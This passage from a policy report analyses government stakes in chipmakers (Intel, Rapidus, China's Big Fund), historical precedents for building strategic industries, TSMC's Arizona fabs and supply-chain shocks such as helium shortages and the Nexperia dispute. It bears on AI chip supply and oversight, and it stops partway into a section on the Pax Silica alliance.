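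One term does influence what Intel makes. Commerce holds a five-year warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. If Intel sold the foundry when its shares stood at $62.54, their price in late 2026, the warrant would be worth about $10.2 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. That gives Intel a strong reason to keep the factories, but does not oblige it to run them well or to make any particular chip. In its second-quarter 2026 report, Intel said it did not expect the warrant to become exercisable.

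By the three tests, the United States has gone from funder to minority shareholder, and its role is still enabling. The Commerce Department agreed to give up most of the control that would normally come with its shares in Intel, although President Trump wrote that the country now "fully owns and controls" 10% of the company.

The stake is also smaller than 10%. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) put the original stake at 9.9% of fully diluted shares, a count that includes shares a company may have to issue later. Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, put it at 8.4% on 20 March 2026, ahead of the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock. Even that figure includes all the shares in escrow. About 143 million were still there at the end of June, so Commerce owned only about 290 million outright.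 In the third quarter Intel (2026) raised $23 billion by selling new shares to the public. If the government bought none of them, the sale would cut its holding to about 8% at any price between $62.54 and the year's peak of $142.35.

### Coercion, conflicts of interest and the return to taxpayers

Critics object first to how the government got the shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, later sued over the deal, and court papers from his case became public in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* reports that, according to internal notes, the Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro warned Intel's finance chief against "thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro allegedly added that the board could refuse, but that he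 could not predict the consequences. In The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*, Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute calls this "straight-up coercion" and fears that companies will start making decisions to please politicians.

Intel's lawyers dispute the lawsuit's account and say the two sides negotiated a deal that benefits both. The Commerce Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows it to enter into whatever transactions may be necessary. Intel had warned investors in its notice that courts, Congress or a later administration might find the deal unauthorised or void.

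If the notes are accurate, the government successfully pressured Intel before owning any of its shares, because Intel badly needed the grants and the president had already attacked its chief executive. A government with those means can pressure a company whether or not it becomes an owner. Written conditions that apply to every applicant and can be enforced in court at least limit what officials can demand.

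A second objection is that the state now has a financial interest in the share price of a company it regulates. Jacobs reports in *Intel shareholders uneasy after Washington converts CHIPS funding into ownership* that Robert McCormick, head of the Council of Institutional Investors, warned of conflicts between national interests and corporate strategy. Intel's competitors have reason to worry too, since the department that owns part of Intel also decides who receives grants and export licences. Intel told investors that the stake could subject it to foreign-subsidy laws abroad, where it earned 76% of its revenue in 2024.

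The critics' third complaint is that the state is picking winners. A Los Angeles Times opinion column argues that officials may lack the expertise to choose companies and that a stake in one can disadvantage more promising rivals. Intel was a risky choice in 2025 because it had largely missed the AI boom. The Fitch rating agency thought the deal gave Intel cash but did not address weak demand for its products.

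Defenders of the government's stake in Intel point mainly to its financial return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the stake as a correction to grants he had called "giveaways". Under the old contract, taxpayers would have paid Intel the same money and received no shares. The full holding was worth $27.1 billion in late 2026, down from a peak of $61.7 billion in June. As of the end of June, Commerce still had to make about $2.9 billion in Secure Enclave payments to receive all of the shares.

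This is a gain for taxpayers, at least on paper, but most of it came from Intel's other shareholders, who now own less of the company. A higher share price also makes the deal more expensive for Intel, which must hand over each escrowed share for $20 whatever its market value. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel recorded a $12.5 billion accounting loss on those shares, which turned an operating profit of $1.8 billion into a net loss of $11 billion.

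It is harder to judge whether the stake has helped to build a second source of advanced chips. Intel's foundry earned $293 million from outside customers in the second quarter of 2026, up from $22 million a year earlier. That was only about 5% of its revenue, with nearly all the rest coming from other parts of Intel, and the foundry made an operating loss of $2.1 billion. SoftBank and Nvidia also agreed to invest in Intel in 2025, and demand for its data-centre processors grew strongly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the government. Nor does the government have to be a patient investor. Commerce had to keep its shares for only a year, and since August 2026 it has been free to sell those outside escrow through broad public offerings.

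### Shares as a regular condition of aid

The Intel deal began as a change to one company's grant, but Commerce now has a standing programme for investments of this kind. Its research office decides whether to fund an applicant's project with a grant or invest directly in the company. Officials consider which option would do more for innovation and which is more likely to earn the government a positive return. They may require shares, warrants, patent licences or royalties as a condition of an award. In May 2026 Commerce announced letters of intent with nine companies for over $2 billion in proposed awards. Mondaq's update finds that every award announced under the programme so far appears to involve a minority, non-controlling stake.

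Mazzucato's argument supports this, since a state that owns part of many young companies can use its gains on a few to cover its losses on the others. But requiring a positive return fits poorly with the usual reason for subsidies, which is that public money does the most good in socially beneficial projects that private investors won't fund because they can't capture enough of the benefit. Officials who have to show a profit will be drawn to companies that could have found private money anyway. The programme's other criterion, whether an award would spur innovation, may offset this, but only if officials are willing to accept some losses.

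None of these stakes makes the government a producer. The programme's requirements on research security, domestic production and intellectual property are conditions of the award, so the government could impose them without owning any shares.

### Taiwan, Japan and China

Taiwan's role in founding TSMC, the world's most successful foundry, is the standard example of a state going beyond enabling and succeeding. Taiwan's government research institute, ITRI, licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and trained engineers on its own pilot line. When TSMC was founded in 1987, the government supplied about 48% of the capital and the Dutch company Philips about 28%. Most of the rest came from wealthy Taiwanese families, and the historian Chris Miller recounts in *Chip War* (2022) that officials put heavy pressure on reluctant investors. Political pressure on private business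 is also the main charge against the Intel deal.

Taiwan's state thus carried nearly half of the initial risk, but it let Morris Chang, a veteran of Texas Instruments, run the company. Chang planned to manufacture only for other companies, so TSMC's customers would largely decide which chips it made. In Evans's terms, the state was a midwife. It later sold most of its shares and now holds about 6%. To restrict sales to Huawei and SMIC in 2025, Taiwan added them to its export-control list, which binds every Taiwanese company. TSMC's success does not prove that the method works in general, because governments elsewhere have backed chip companies without similar success.

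Japan is now trying something similar with Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido using technology from IBM. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, initially invested ¥7.3 billion. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion, more than 200 times as much. Much of this came through research contracts under which a state agency owns the equipment Rapidus uses. In 2025 Japan changed its law so that another agency could buy shares in Rapidus and guarantee its loans. The government planned a first investment of ¥100 billion and a "golden share", which lets its holder veto major decisions.

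Rapidus shows how the three tests can classify the same company differently. Its managers run the plant and look for customers, which makes it a private company. But if it fails, the public will bear nearly all of the loss, as though the state were the producer. Private owners with so little at stake have less reason to stop a failing project, and a government that has spent so much will also find it hard to stop. A golden share could keep the company's technology out of foreign hands, but it would not by itself let officials decide who may use the chips or for what.

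China has made the most use of state ownership. Its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and added about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The finance ministry, a state development bank and other state-owned investors supplied most of the money. The fund buys stakes in companies across the supply chain, including the foundry SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, and usually stays a minority owner.

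On its own, the fund is a shareholder much like the US Commerce Department. But local governments and state-owned companies often hold shares in the same firms, and the Communist Party has its own organisation inside many of them. Minority stakes can then add up to state control, even though professional managers run the factories. This makes the Big Fund closer to state production than any American or Taiwanese stake. The fund also illustrates the risk Evans described, that officials grow too close to industry. In 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities began investigating its head and several managers connected with it.

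The Chinese state could probably use this control to impose safety rules on its chipmakers. But the fund is meant to make China less dependent on foreign suppliers, and its success would leave foreign governments with less power to oversee Chinese compute.

### Whether ownership gives any hold over AI safety

A government that wants safer AI needs to know who is buying large numbers of AI chips, and it may want manufacturers to build security features into them. The Intel stake helps with neither, because Commerce gets no special information as a shareholder and must usually vote as the board recommends. At the annual meeting in May 2026, one shareholder proposed that Intel report on its exposure to China, which matters to the government because it restricts chip sales there. The board recommended voting against the proposal, so Commerce had to do so unless one of the exceptions applied.

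The stake is also in the wrong company for this purpose. Intel's strength is in general-purpose processors, whereas TSMC makes nearly all AI chips and Nvidia designs most of them. A majority owner of Nvidia or TSMC could order safety features even if they reduced profit. But that order would apply to only one company, while a regulation could impose the same duty on all its competitors as well.

Owning shares in chip companies can conflict with safety, because a state that profits from chip sales has a reason to permit more of them. The same problem arises when a government takes a cut of the sales it licenses. The United States takes 25% of Nvidia's H200 sales to China, up from 15% in an earlier deal for the weaker H20. Officials may have judged both sales acceptable on security grounds, but the payments make that judgement harder to trust.

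Grants and purchases look more useful. Commerce already uses grant contracts to limit where companies expand, and it could also use them to require better customer records or tamper-resistant hardware. A government that buys chips can require such features in its orders, and manufacturers may then offer them to everyone if a single design is cheaper to make. This approach works only on companies that want the money. Intel needed its grant badly in 2025, but Nvidia can pay for its own expansion, so a government that wants to change Nvidia's chips will probably have to regulate them.

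## Why concentrated chip manufacturing limits lessons from other industries

Supporters of public spending on chips often argue that because governments have built up strategic industries before, sometimes very quickly, they could do the same for AI chips with enough money. This argument matters for safety as well as supply, because a government that expects to have its own source of chips within a few years will plan differently from one that must keep dealing with TSMC.

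The analogy works only if the earlier industry resembled chipmaking in the ways that made the policy succeed. Five conditions matter most:

1. Several firms can already make the product, or nearly can.
2. People who know how to make it can write their knowledge down and pass it on.
3. The materials and machines are available at home.
4. New plants can start producing within a few years.
5. Somebody will buy the output.

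### Four precedents

By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber, as the economic historian Alexander Field recounts. The US government built factories to make synthetic rubber, mostly a type called Buna-S, and had private companies run them. It owned the plants and carried the risk, so its role was close to a producer's. According to PSLC, a polymer education centre, Buna-S output rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943 and 756,042 in 1945. The largest plant, in West Virginia, began operating seven months after construction started.

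The companies could move this fast because they already knew what to build. German chemists had invented Buna-S, and Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to it. In August 1940, well before the United States entered the war, company officials brought the government preliminary plans for plants making 100,000 tons a year. The main producers later agreed to share patents and technical information. NIST, the US standards agency, describes 15 government-funded plants required to meet the same specifications. The raw materials were oil and grain alcohol, and the Rubber Survey Committee, which President Roosevelt appointed in 1942, wanted new alcohol plants near the grain-producing states. The army also needed tyres at almost any price. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* gives a wartime price of 36 cents a pound for Buna-S, compared with a peacetime average of about 10 cents for natural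 rubber.

The programme still started late. Solo (1958), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate, found that in 1939 officials had apparently given no thought to producing a substitute. Field accuses Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending, of responding slowly to a danger many people had foreseen, and counts the resulting shortage among the causes of a sharp fall in American manufacturing productivity during the war.

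SEMATECH, the second precedent, comes from the chip industry itself. In 1987, after Japanese firms had taken much of the world market, 14 American companies formed the consortium to improve their production technology. It did not make chips for sale. The Defense Department paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Members contributed 1% of their chip sales, up to $15 million each, and sent engineers to a shared site in Texas.

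American chipmakers later recovered, but it is hard to tell how much SEMATECH contributed. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) examined a narrower question, whether membership raised or lowered companies' research spending. An increase would suggest that the subsidy had paid for work that no company would fund alone because its rivals would benefit too, while a decrease would suggest that members had stopped duplicating each other's work, which they had good reason to do without public money. Irwin and Klenow compared six members with other American chip companies and estimated that membership reduced research spending by about $300 million a year in total.

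That estimate is shaky because Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. One published figure, a cut worth 1.04% of sales, came out at only 0.01%, although another, of 1.53%, held up. Adding more companies and years did not make the results stable. They accept that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but deny that this shows the subsidy was unnecessary, since sharing early work can make further projects worth doing. They put more weight on the fact that members kept the consortium going, and paid more than before, after federal funding ended in 1996. SEMATECH therefore seems to have been useful to firms that already knew how to make chips, but an all-American consortium today would have only one member, Intel, that can make leading-edge processors.

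Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine programme, began in May 2020 and committed more than $10 billion. Officials backed six vaccines, ordered doses in advance and paid for production before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Regulators authorised the first two in December. Manufacturing went more slowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March.

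The vaccine makers could hand over their methods quickly. Moderna had never brought a product to market, but it taught its process to Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, which was producing batches within months. The programme could also survive some failures because it backed six vaccines. A government cannot spread its risk this way among leading-edge chipmakers, because only three exist.

Making large airliners is the closest match to chipmaking, since few companies do it and development costs are enormous. France and West Germany set up Airbus in 1970 to compete with American manufacturers. European governments lent it money to develop new aircraft, and it repaid them out of sales. Airbus delivered its first airliner in 1974 but did not overtake Boeing in yearly deliveries until 2003. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of the loans broke its subsidy rules.

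The Airbus partners had built aircraft for decades, and they could buy engines from General Electric in the United States. They also had time to learn. The A320 entered service in 1988, and Airbus still sells updated versions of it. A chip process stays at the leading edge for only two or three years, so a new chipmaker may master one process just as customers move to the next.

| Condition | Synthetic rubber | SEMATECH | Warp Speed | Airbus | Leading-edge chips |
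|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several capable firms | Yes | Yes, 14 members | Yes | Yes | Three, one dominant |
| Knowledge easy to move | Yes | Partly, through exchanged staff | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Inputs at home | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No, but US engines were for sale | No, in any country |
| Output within a few years | Yes | Built no commercial plants | Yes, in months | First aircraft yes, parity no | Only for an experienced firm |
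| Assured buyer | Yes, the state | No | Yes, the state | Partly, state-owned airlines | Strong demand, but mostly for TSMC's chips |

### Why so few firms can make these chips

A new chip plant, or fab, costs about $20 billion (Bown and Wang, 2024), and one that makes 2 nm chips costs $25 billion to $35 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). A company that writes off a $30 billion fab over five years takes a charge of $6 billion a year. In mid-2026 Intel's foundry was earning only about $1.2 billion a year from outside customers. TSMC can spread such costs over far more customers and pay for new plants out of profit. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, more than the CHIPS Act provided for the whole American industry over several years.

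Money alone doesn't produce working chips. A new process starts with a low yield, which engineers raise by running wafers, finding defects and adjusting hundreds of steps. A foundry with few orders has fewer wafers to learn from, so its yield improves more slowly, and that deters the customers it needs.

Much of what chip engineers learn is tacit, meaning they can do it but struggle to explain it in writing. SEMATECH's members said that technology spread most easily through personal contact. TSMC ran into the same difficulty in Arizona. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, trained American recruits at its Taiwanese plants, and in 2023 blamed a delay on a shortage of skilled workers.

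No single country has all the suppliers a fab needs, either. ASML alone buys from about 5,000 companies, including the German firms that make the mirrors and lasers for its EUV machines. According to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Even ordinary supplies can come from abroad. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in early 2025 that the company was shipping sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucking it to Arizona because American supplies cost so much more.

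Chip customers find it hard to switch foundries. Engineers design a chip around one foundry's rules and use IP cores tested on its process. To move to another foundry, they must redo much of the design and testing, which can take a year or more, and the new foundry's yield may be worse. Few customers will accept that delay and risk for a modest discount.

### How much a newcomer can learn from others

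Learning by doing is the fall in production costs that comes with experience. If companies learn only from their own output, an early leader may be almost impossible to catch, but a latecomer has a better chance if companies also learn from each other.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated both effects from 17,089 survey responses about chip orders between 2004 and 2019. The responses give the price, quantity, type of wafer and country of manufacture. In their model, the cost of making a wafer is proportional to *H*^−0.36, where *H* is the producer's experience:

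*H* = own output of this technology + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output of this technology

Each doubling of *H* cuts the cost by about 22% (95% confidence interval 16% to 28%). A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad. But the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as many wafers as any single foundry, so foreign experience can matter more in total.

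Suppose a leading chipmaker has made a million wafers with a new process and a newcomer has made none. The newcomer benefits from 14% of the leader's experience, so its first wafers cost about twice as much as the leader's. After it has made 250,000 wafers, its costs are still about 40% higher than the leader's, even if the leader makes no more in the meantime. This example leaves out the cost of the plant and experience with earlier processes, both of which favour the leader.

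The estimated value of foreign experience is based largely on the prices that later producers charged. When Chinese foundries began making 90 nm chips, they charged much less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries, and their prices then fell more slowly. Goldberg and colleagues infer that the Chinese foundries had already learned from the leaders. When the researchers ignored learning across borders and between technologies, the estimated saving from each doubling fell to 4.5%. They cannot rule out that temporary subsidies explain the low initial prices, but they found the same pattern in other countries, which makes an explanation specific to China less likely.

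These results may not hold for AI chips. The data end in 2019, before TSMC began volume production at 5 nm, and do not cover memory. They also record only the country where each wafer was made, so the model treats each country as a single company.

Some other industries learn at about this speed too. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour cost of an aircraft fell by about 20% with each doubling of output, yet Airbus still caught up. Catching up is harder in chips because they combine learning with short product generations, expensive plants and knowledge that companies can withhold. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that much of the learning spreads across borders through customers, equipment makers such as ASML, licences and engineers who change jobs. A company or a government can block many of these routes. Taiwan's government, for instance, wants TSMC's newest processes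 to stay in Taiwan.

### TSMC in Arizona

Arizona is the best current test of whether public policy can move leading-edge production. TSMC announced its first fab there in May 2020, at a planned cost of $12 billion. The first stages have gone as follows:

| Fab | Process | Date first promised | Position in late 2026 | Volume production in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm (announced as 5 nm) | 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 | 2022 |
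| Second | 3 nm | 2026, later moved to 2028 | Target of third quarter 2027 | Late 2022 |
| Third | 2 nm or newer | By 2030 | Equipment due from September 2027 | Late 2025 |

The first fab met its original date, although TSMC had warned in 2023 that production would slip to 2025. The second will start production later than originally planned but earlier than the revised date. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that Wei brought the date forward because American customers wanted chips sooner. The current target comes from EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026), which also reports that TSMC had scheduled groundbreaking on a fifth phase for 4 December 2026.

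TSMC is getting faster at building fabs abroad. Its first Arizona fab took up to three years to build. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, says that TSMC has since cut construction times abroad from about six quarters to four or five. Even so, Arizona will start making 3 nm chips almost five years after Taiwan did. The Arizona site can already make processors for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but not for Rubin.

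Making chips in the United States seems to add less cost than many people feared. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that it cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost TSMC less than 10% more, because most of the expense is equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, put the difference for her company's chips at 5% to 20%. These figures measure different things, and Chang gave his before TSMC's Arizona fab opened. By July 2026, the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

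TSMC still makes only a small part of its output in Arizona. The 2020 plan was for 20,000 wafers a month there, about 1.4% of TSMC's worldwide capacity in 2024. Hartware reports projections that plants outside Taiwan will have about 20% of TSMC's total capacity by 2028. It also reports a projection that the United States could have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below by 2030, which would leave most of the newest production in Taiwan.

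Packaging is further behind. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed off the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but such wafers had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging before they became usable AI chips. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in Arizona. TechSpot still described complete production in the United States in July 2026 as something future plants would make possible. Until such plants are running, a crisis that closes Taiwan's ports would also stop most AI chips made from Arizona wafers.

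In July 2026, TSMC promised another $100 billion for its Arizona site, which will pay for at least four more 2 nm fabs, according to James's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026). Its planned American investment now totals $265 billion, for 12 chipmaking and packaging plants, according to Verdict's *TSMC adds $100bn to US Arizona plan* (2026). TSMC gave no timetable for the new plants and said the pace would depend on demand.

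It is unclear how much of this is due to subsidies. TSMC's CHIPS Act grants are worth up to $6.6 billion, about 2.5% of the planned investment, though the tax credit could be worth much more. The company announced its first Arizona fab two years before the Act passed, and later expansions followed tariff threats and customer orders. The Arizona project shows that an experienced manufacturer can reproduce its process abroad in about four years, but it provides little evidence about whether a government could create another TSMC.

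### Whether policy can undo the concentration

Some economists and officials think this account overstates how permanent concentration is. Around 2002, more than 20 companies were making chips with the newest process, and Taiwan's lead is more recent. Governments also did much to create today's leaders. In 1965, the US military bought 72% of the integrated circuits American firms produced, and it required its contractors to share technology. Policy may therefore be able to change the present pattern.

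When South Korea's government made chips a priority in the late 1970s, the country's income per person was $459, about the same as in Guatemala. The state protected the home market, built an industrial estate and paid for most chip research through the 1980s. A public research institute worked with large companies such as Samsung. Japan had earlier used its control over technology imports to help its firms, and officials forced changes to 40% of the licensing agreements that companies submitted. Taiwan relied on the public pilot line that preceded TSMC.

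Goldberg and colleagues conclude from this history that government support was critical, but they find no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Korea's three main chip companies made 22 technology agreements with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985. Many American companies were willing to sell technology at the time, and Japan, Korea and Taiwan were all Cold War allies of the United States. China has used similar policies with less access to foreign technology and has not reached the leading edge.

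A country that wants to follow Korea today has fewer potential sources of technology. TSMC has little reason to train a competitor, and Intel and Samsung are trying to catch up. Japan's Rapidus has instead licensed 2 nm technology from IBM, which no longer runs its own chip factories. If Rapidus reaches good yields in volume, that will be strong evidence that a new entrant can still succeed with state help. A completely different way of making chips could also make it easier for new companies to enter the industry, but Barnett thinks this is unlikely soon because new processes have historically taken decades to mature.

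History therefore suggests that concentration can change, but gives little reason to expect this to happen quickly. Synthetic rubber and Warp Speed are the weakest guides to leading-edge fabrication because both programmes expanded production that several firms already understood. They may be better guides to parts of the chain with more suppliers, such as server assembly or some chemicals. SEMATECH is a model for sharing research among Intel, its suppliers and its customers. Airbus is the most useful precedent for building a new competitor, if governments accept its timescale of about 30 years.

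For the next several years, the quickest way for a government to get leading-edge chip production on its own soil is to attract a company that already has it, such as TSMC. This protects supply without adding a manufacturer. TSMC would still have records of where its chips were made and who ordered them, so regulators could seek those records from the same company. But the government hosting the new plants would also gain power over TSMC, and Taiwan would lose some of its power over the company.

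## Resilient supply: diversification, reserves and alliances

A supply chain is resilient if buyers still get most of what they need during a disruption and the rest soon afterwards. A country can be self-sufficient, making everything at home, without being resilient. In 2022 American factories made nearly all the infant formula sold in the United States, yet the closure of one plant in Michigan caused shortages in shops across the country. Efficiency, making a product as cheaply as possible in normal times, often conflicts with resilience, because idle machines and full warehouses cost money every year but help only in a crisis.

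Governments and companies have four main tools for making supply more resilient.

| Tool | What it involves | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Buying from, or building in, several places | The loss of one site, company or country | Fails if the suppliers share a weak point |
| Stockpiles | Holding materials or parts in reserve | Short interruptions | They run out |
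| Spare capacity | Keeping machines that normally stand idle | Outages elsewhere and surges in demand | Expensive, and useless without materials |
| Early warning | Sharing data on stocks, orders and bottlenecks | Shortages that build up slowly | Buys time but adds no supply |

How long a stockpile lasts depends on how much supply its owner has lost. Two months' worth of a material will last 6.7 months if 30% of deliveries stop (2 ÷ 0.30), but only 2.3 months if 88% stop. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had its suppliers hold two to six months' worth of chips. When a global chip shortage began in early 2021, Toyota kept its factories running longer than its rivals did, but by September it too had to cut production, by 40%. Finished AI chips are poorly suited to stockpiling because newer ones soon outperform them.

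Diversification works only if the suppliers are unlikely to fail together. If two plants each have a 5% chance of closing in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both close is 0.25%. If both depend on the same port, the chance that both close could be close to 5%.

### Why the scarcest step sets output

An AI chip needs a processor (logic), memory and packaging, and extra amounts of one cannot replace another. Output therefore equals the smallest of the three. Suppose an industry can make 100 units of each a month:

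| Situation | Logic | Memory | Packaging | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New logic plant abroad | 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, with a packaging outage | 130 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| New packaging plant abroad instead, same outage | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The new logic plant adds no output, either in a normal month or during the outage. Adding the same 30 units of capacity to packaging would have quadrupled output during the outage and sped up the recovery. If the outage lasts two months and the other steps keep running at 100, unfinished parts for 120 chips pile up, and the spare 30 units a month can clear them in four months. Without spare packaging capacity, parts for 180 chips pile up and the industry never clears the backlog.

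A government that subsidises only one step of chip production remains exposed to failures at the others. Most public money and attention has so far gone to logic fabs, but TSMC's Arizona wafers still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging.

### Chinese export controls and the fight over Nexperia

China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and most of its germanium, which are used in radio chips, power electronics and optical fibre. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for both metals, and shipments fell to zero that month. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of both to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in response to American tariffs. Ford stopped a Chicago assembly plant for a week in May because it ran short of rare-earth magnets.

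In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which would have covered foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review of licence applications for advanced chipmaking. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China suspended those rules for a year and the gallium and germanium ban until 27 November 2026. The older licensing requirements stayed in force.

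These controls visibly hurt carmakers more than AI chipmakers, whose processors are mostly silicon. Stockpiles work well against this kind of threat. American companies use only around 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, so a government could store several years' supply in one warehouse.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes cheap, simple chips for cars, is closer to the worked example. Wingtech, a Chinese company, owns Nexperia. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took effective control of Nexperia on national security grounds. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the wafers the company makes in Europe. This left Europe with wafers it could not finish. Honda had to halt production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor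 chipmaker Nexperia*.

China lifted its block after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government gave up control in November 2025. The dispute continued because the company had by then split into two hostile halves. The Chinese arm accused the Dutch headquarters of cutting off its wafers, and the Dutch government, though able to take over the headquarters, had no power over a factory in China. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that a year later Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they had set up a competing supply chain in China. An Amsterdam court also imposed interim restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that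 the ruling has no legal effect in China.

### Helium and memory in 2026

Fabs use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases. Qatar normally supplies about a third of the world's helium, which it separates from natural gas. After Iran struck its Ras Laffan gas complex, the state company QatarEnergy stopped production there and, on 2 March 2026, declared force majeure, a legal notice that it could not meet its contracts. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that the war also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most Western commercial shipping and that helium prices rose by 40% to 100%.

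Taiwan's chipmakers were more exposed than any other major buyer. They bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Elsewhere, suppliers began rationing helium. The American company Airgas told one customer to expect at most half its usual monthly amount, at a higher price (*Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times).

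The same report puts the lasting damage, which could take up to five years to repair, at 14% of Qatar's annual helium exports. That is only about 5% of world supply, so most of the shortage comes from halted production and closed shipping routes, which could recover much faster if the fighting stopped. In early November 2026, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still put the loss at about 30% of world supply.

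Even so, TSMC's 3 nm lines were full in the third quarter. Helium is a small part of a chip's cost, so chipmakers can probably outbid other users. Asian chipmakers have also turned to American helium, though Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warns that this creates a new dependence. Bigger stockpiles would help only up to a point. The research firm GlobalData, in IT-Online's *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks* (2026), lists a shortage of cylinders, limited purification capacity, long transport times and safety rules among the obstacles.

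A closed strait also threatens Taiwan's electricity, and a fab cannot run without power even if it has a year's helium in reserve. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy, and in recent years it has bought between a quarter and a third of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar. In 2025 its rules required importers to store only 11 days' supply.

The memory shortage arose without an attack, when the three makers of HBM moved production towards it to meet demand from AI companies. Each gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory, so makers of computers and phones got less. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers. Spare capacity would have prevented the shortage, but spreading the same capacity across more countries would not have. Memory makers lost billions in the glut of 2023 and are reluctant to pay for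 idle fabs, though better warning might have persuaded them to start building sooner.

### What a crisis over Taiwan would cost

A war or blockade around Taiwan would be far worse than any of these shocks. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of a year's output, and a blockade about half as much. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, not counting the effects of sanctions or a military response. The two blockade estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Both predate most of the AI boom, so they probably understate how much AI chips would add to the total.

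If TSMC's deliveries ended, the chips already in data centres would keep running. Developers would still have roughly the same compute, but they would lose the growth that new chips provide. Stockpiles and spare capacity could not replace TSMC's output for long, because no other company has idle leading-edge fabs on that scale. Plants outside Taiwan would help if they could also get memory, packaging and materials.

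### Pax Silica

The United States has organised its allies mainly through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg launched it on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain (Hudson Institute, 2026). It aims to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon afterwards, and ten more countries followed in June 2026. A guide on Mondaq counts 24 signatories and concludes that the founding declaration does not appear to bind them as a treaty would.

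On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today printed it in full. The signatories agree on two kinds of things to protect in the supply chain for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI:

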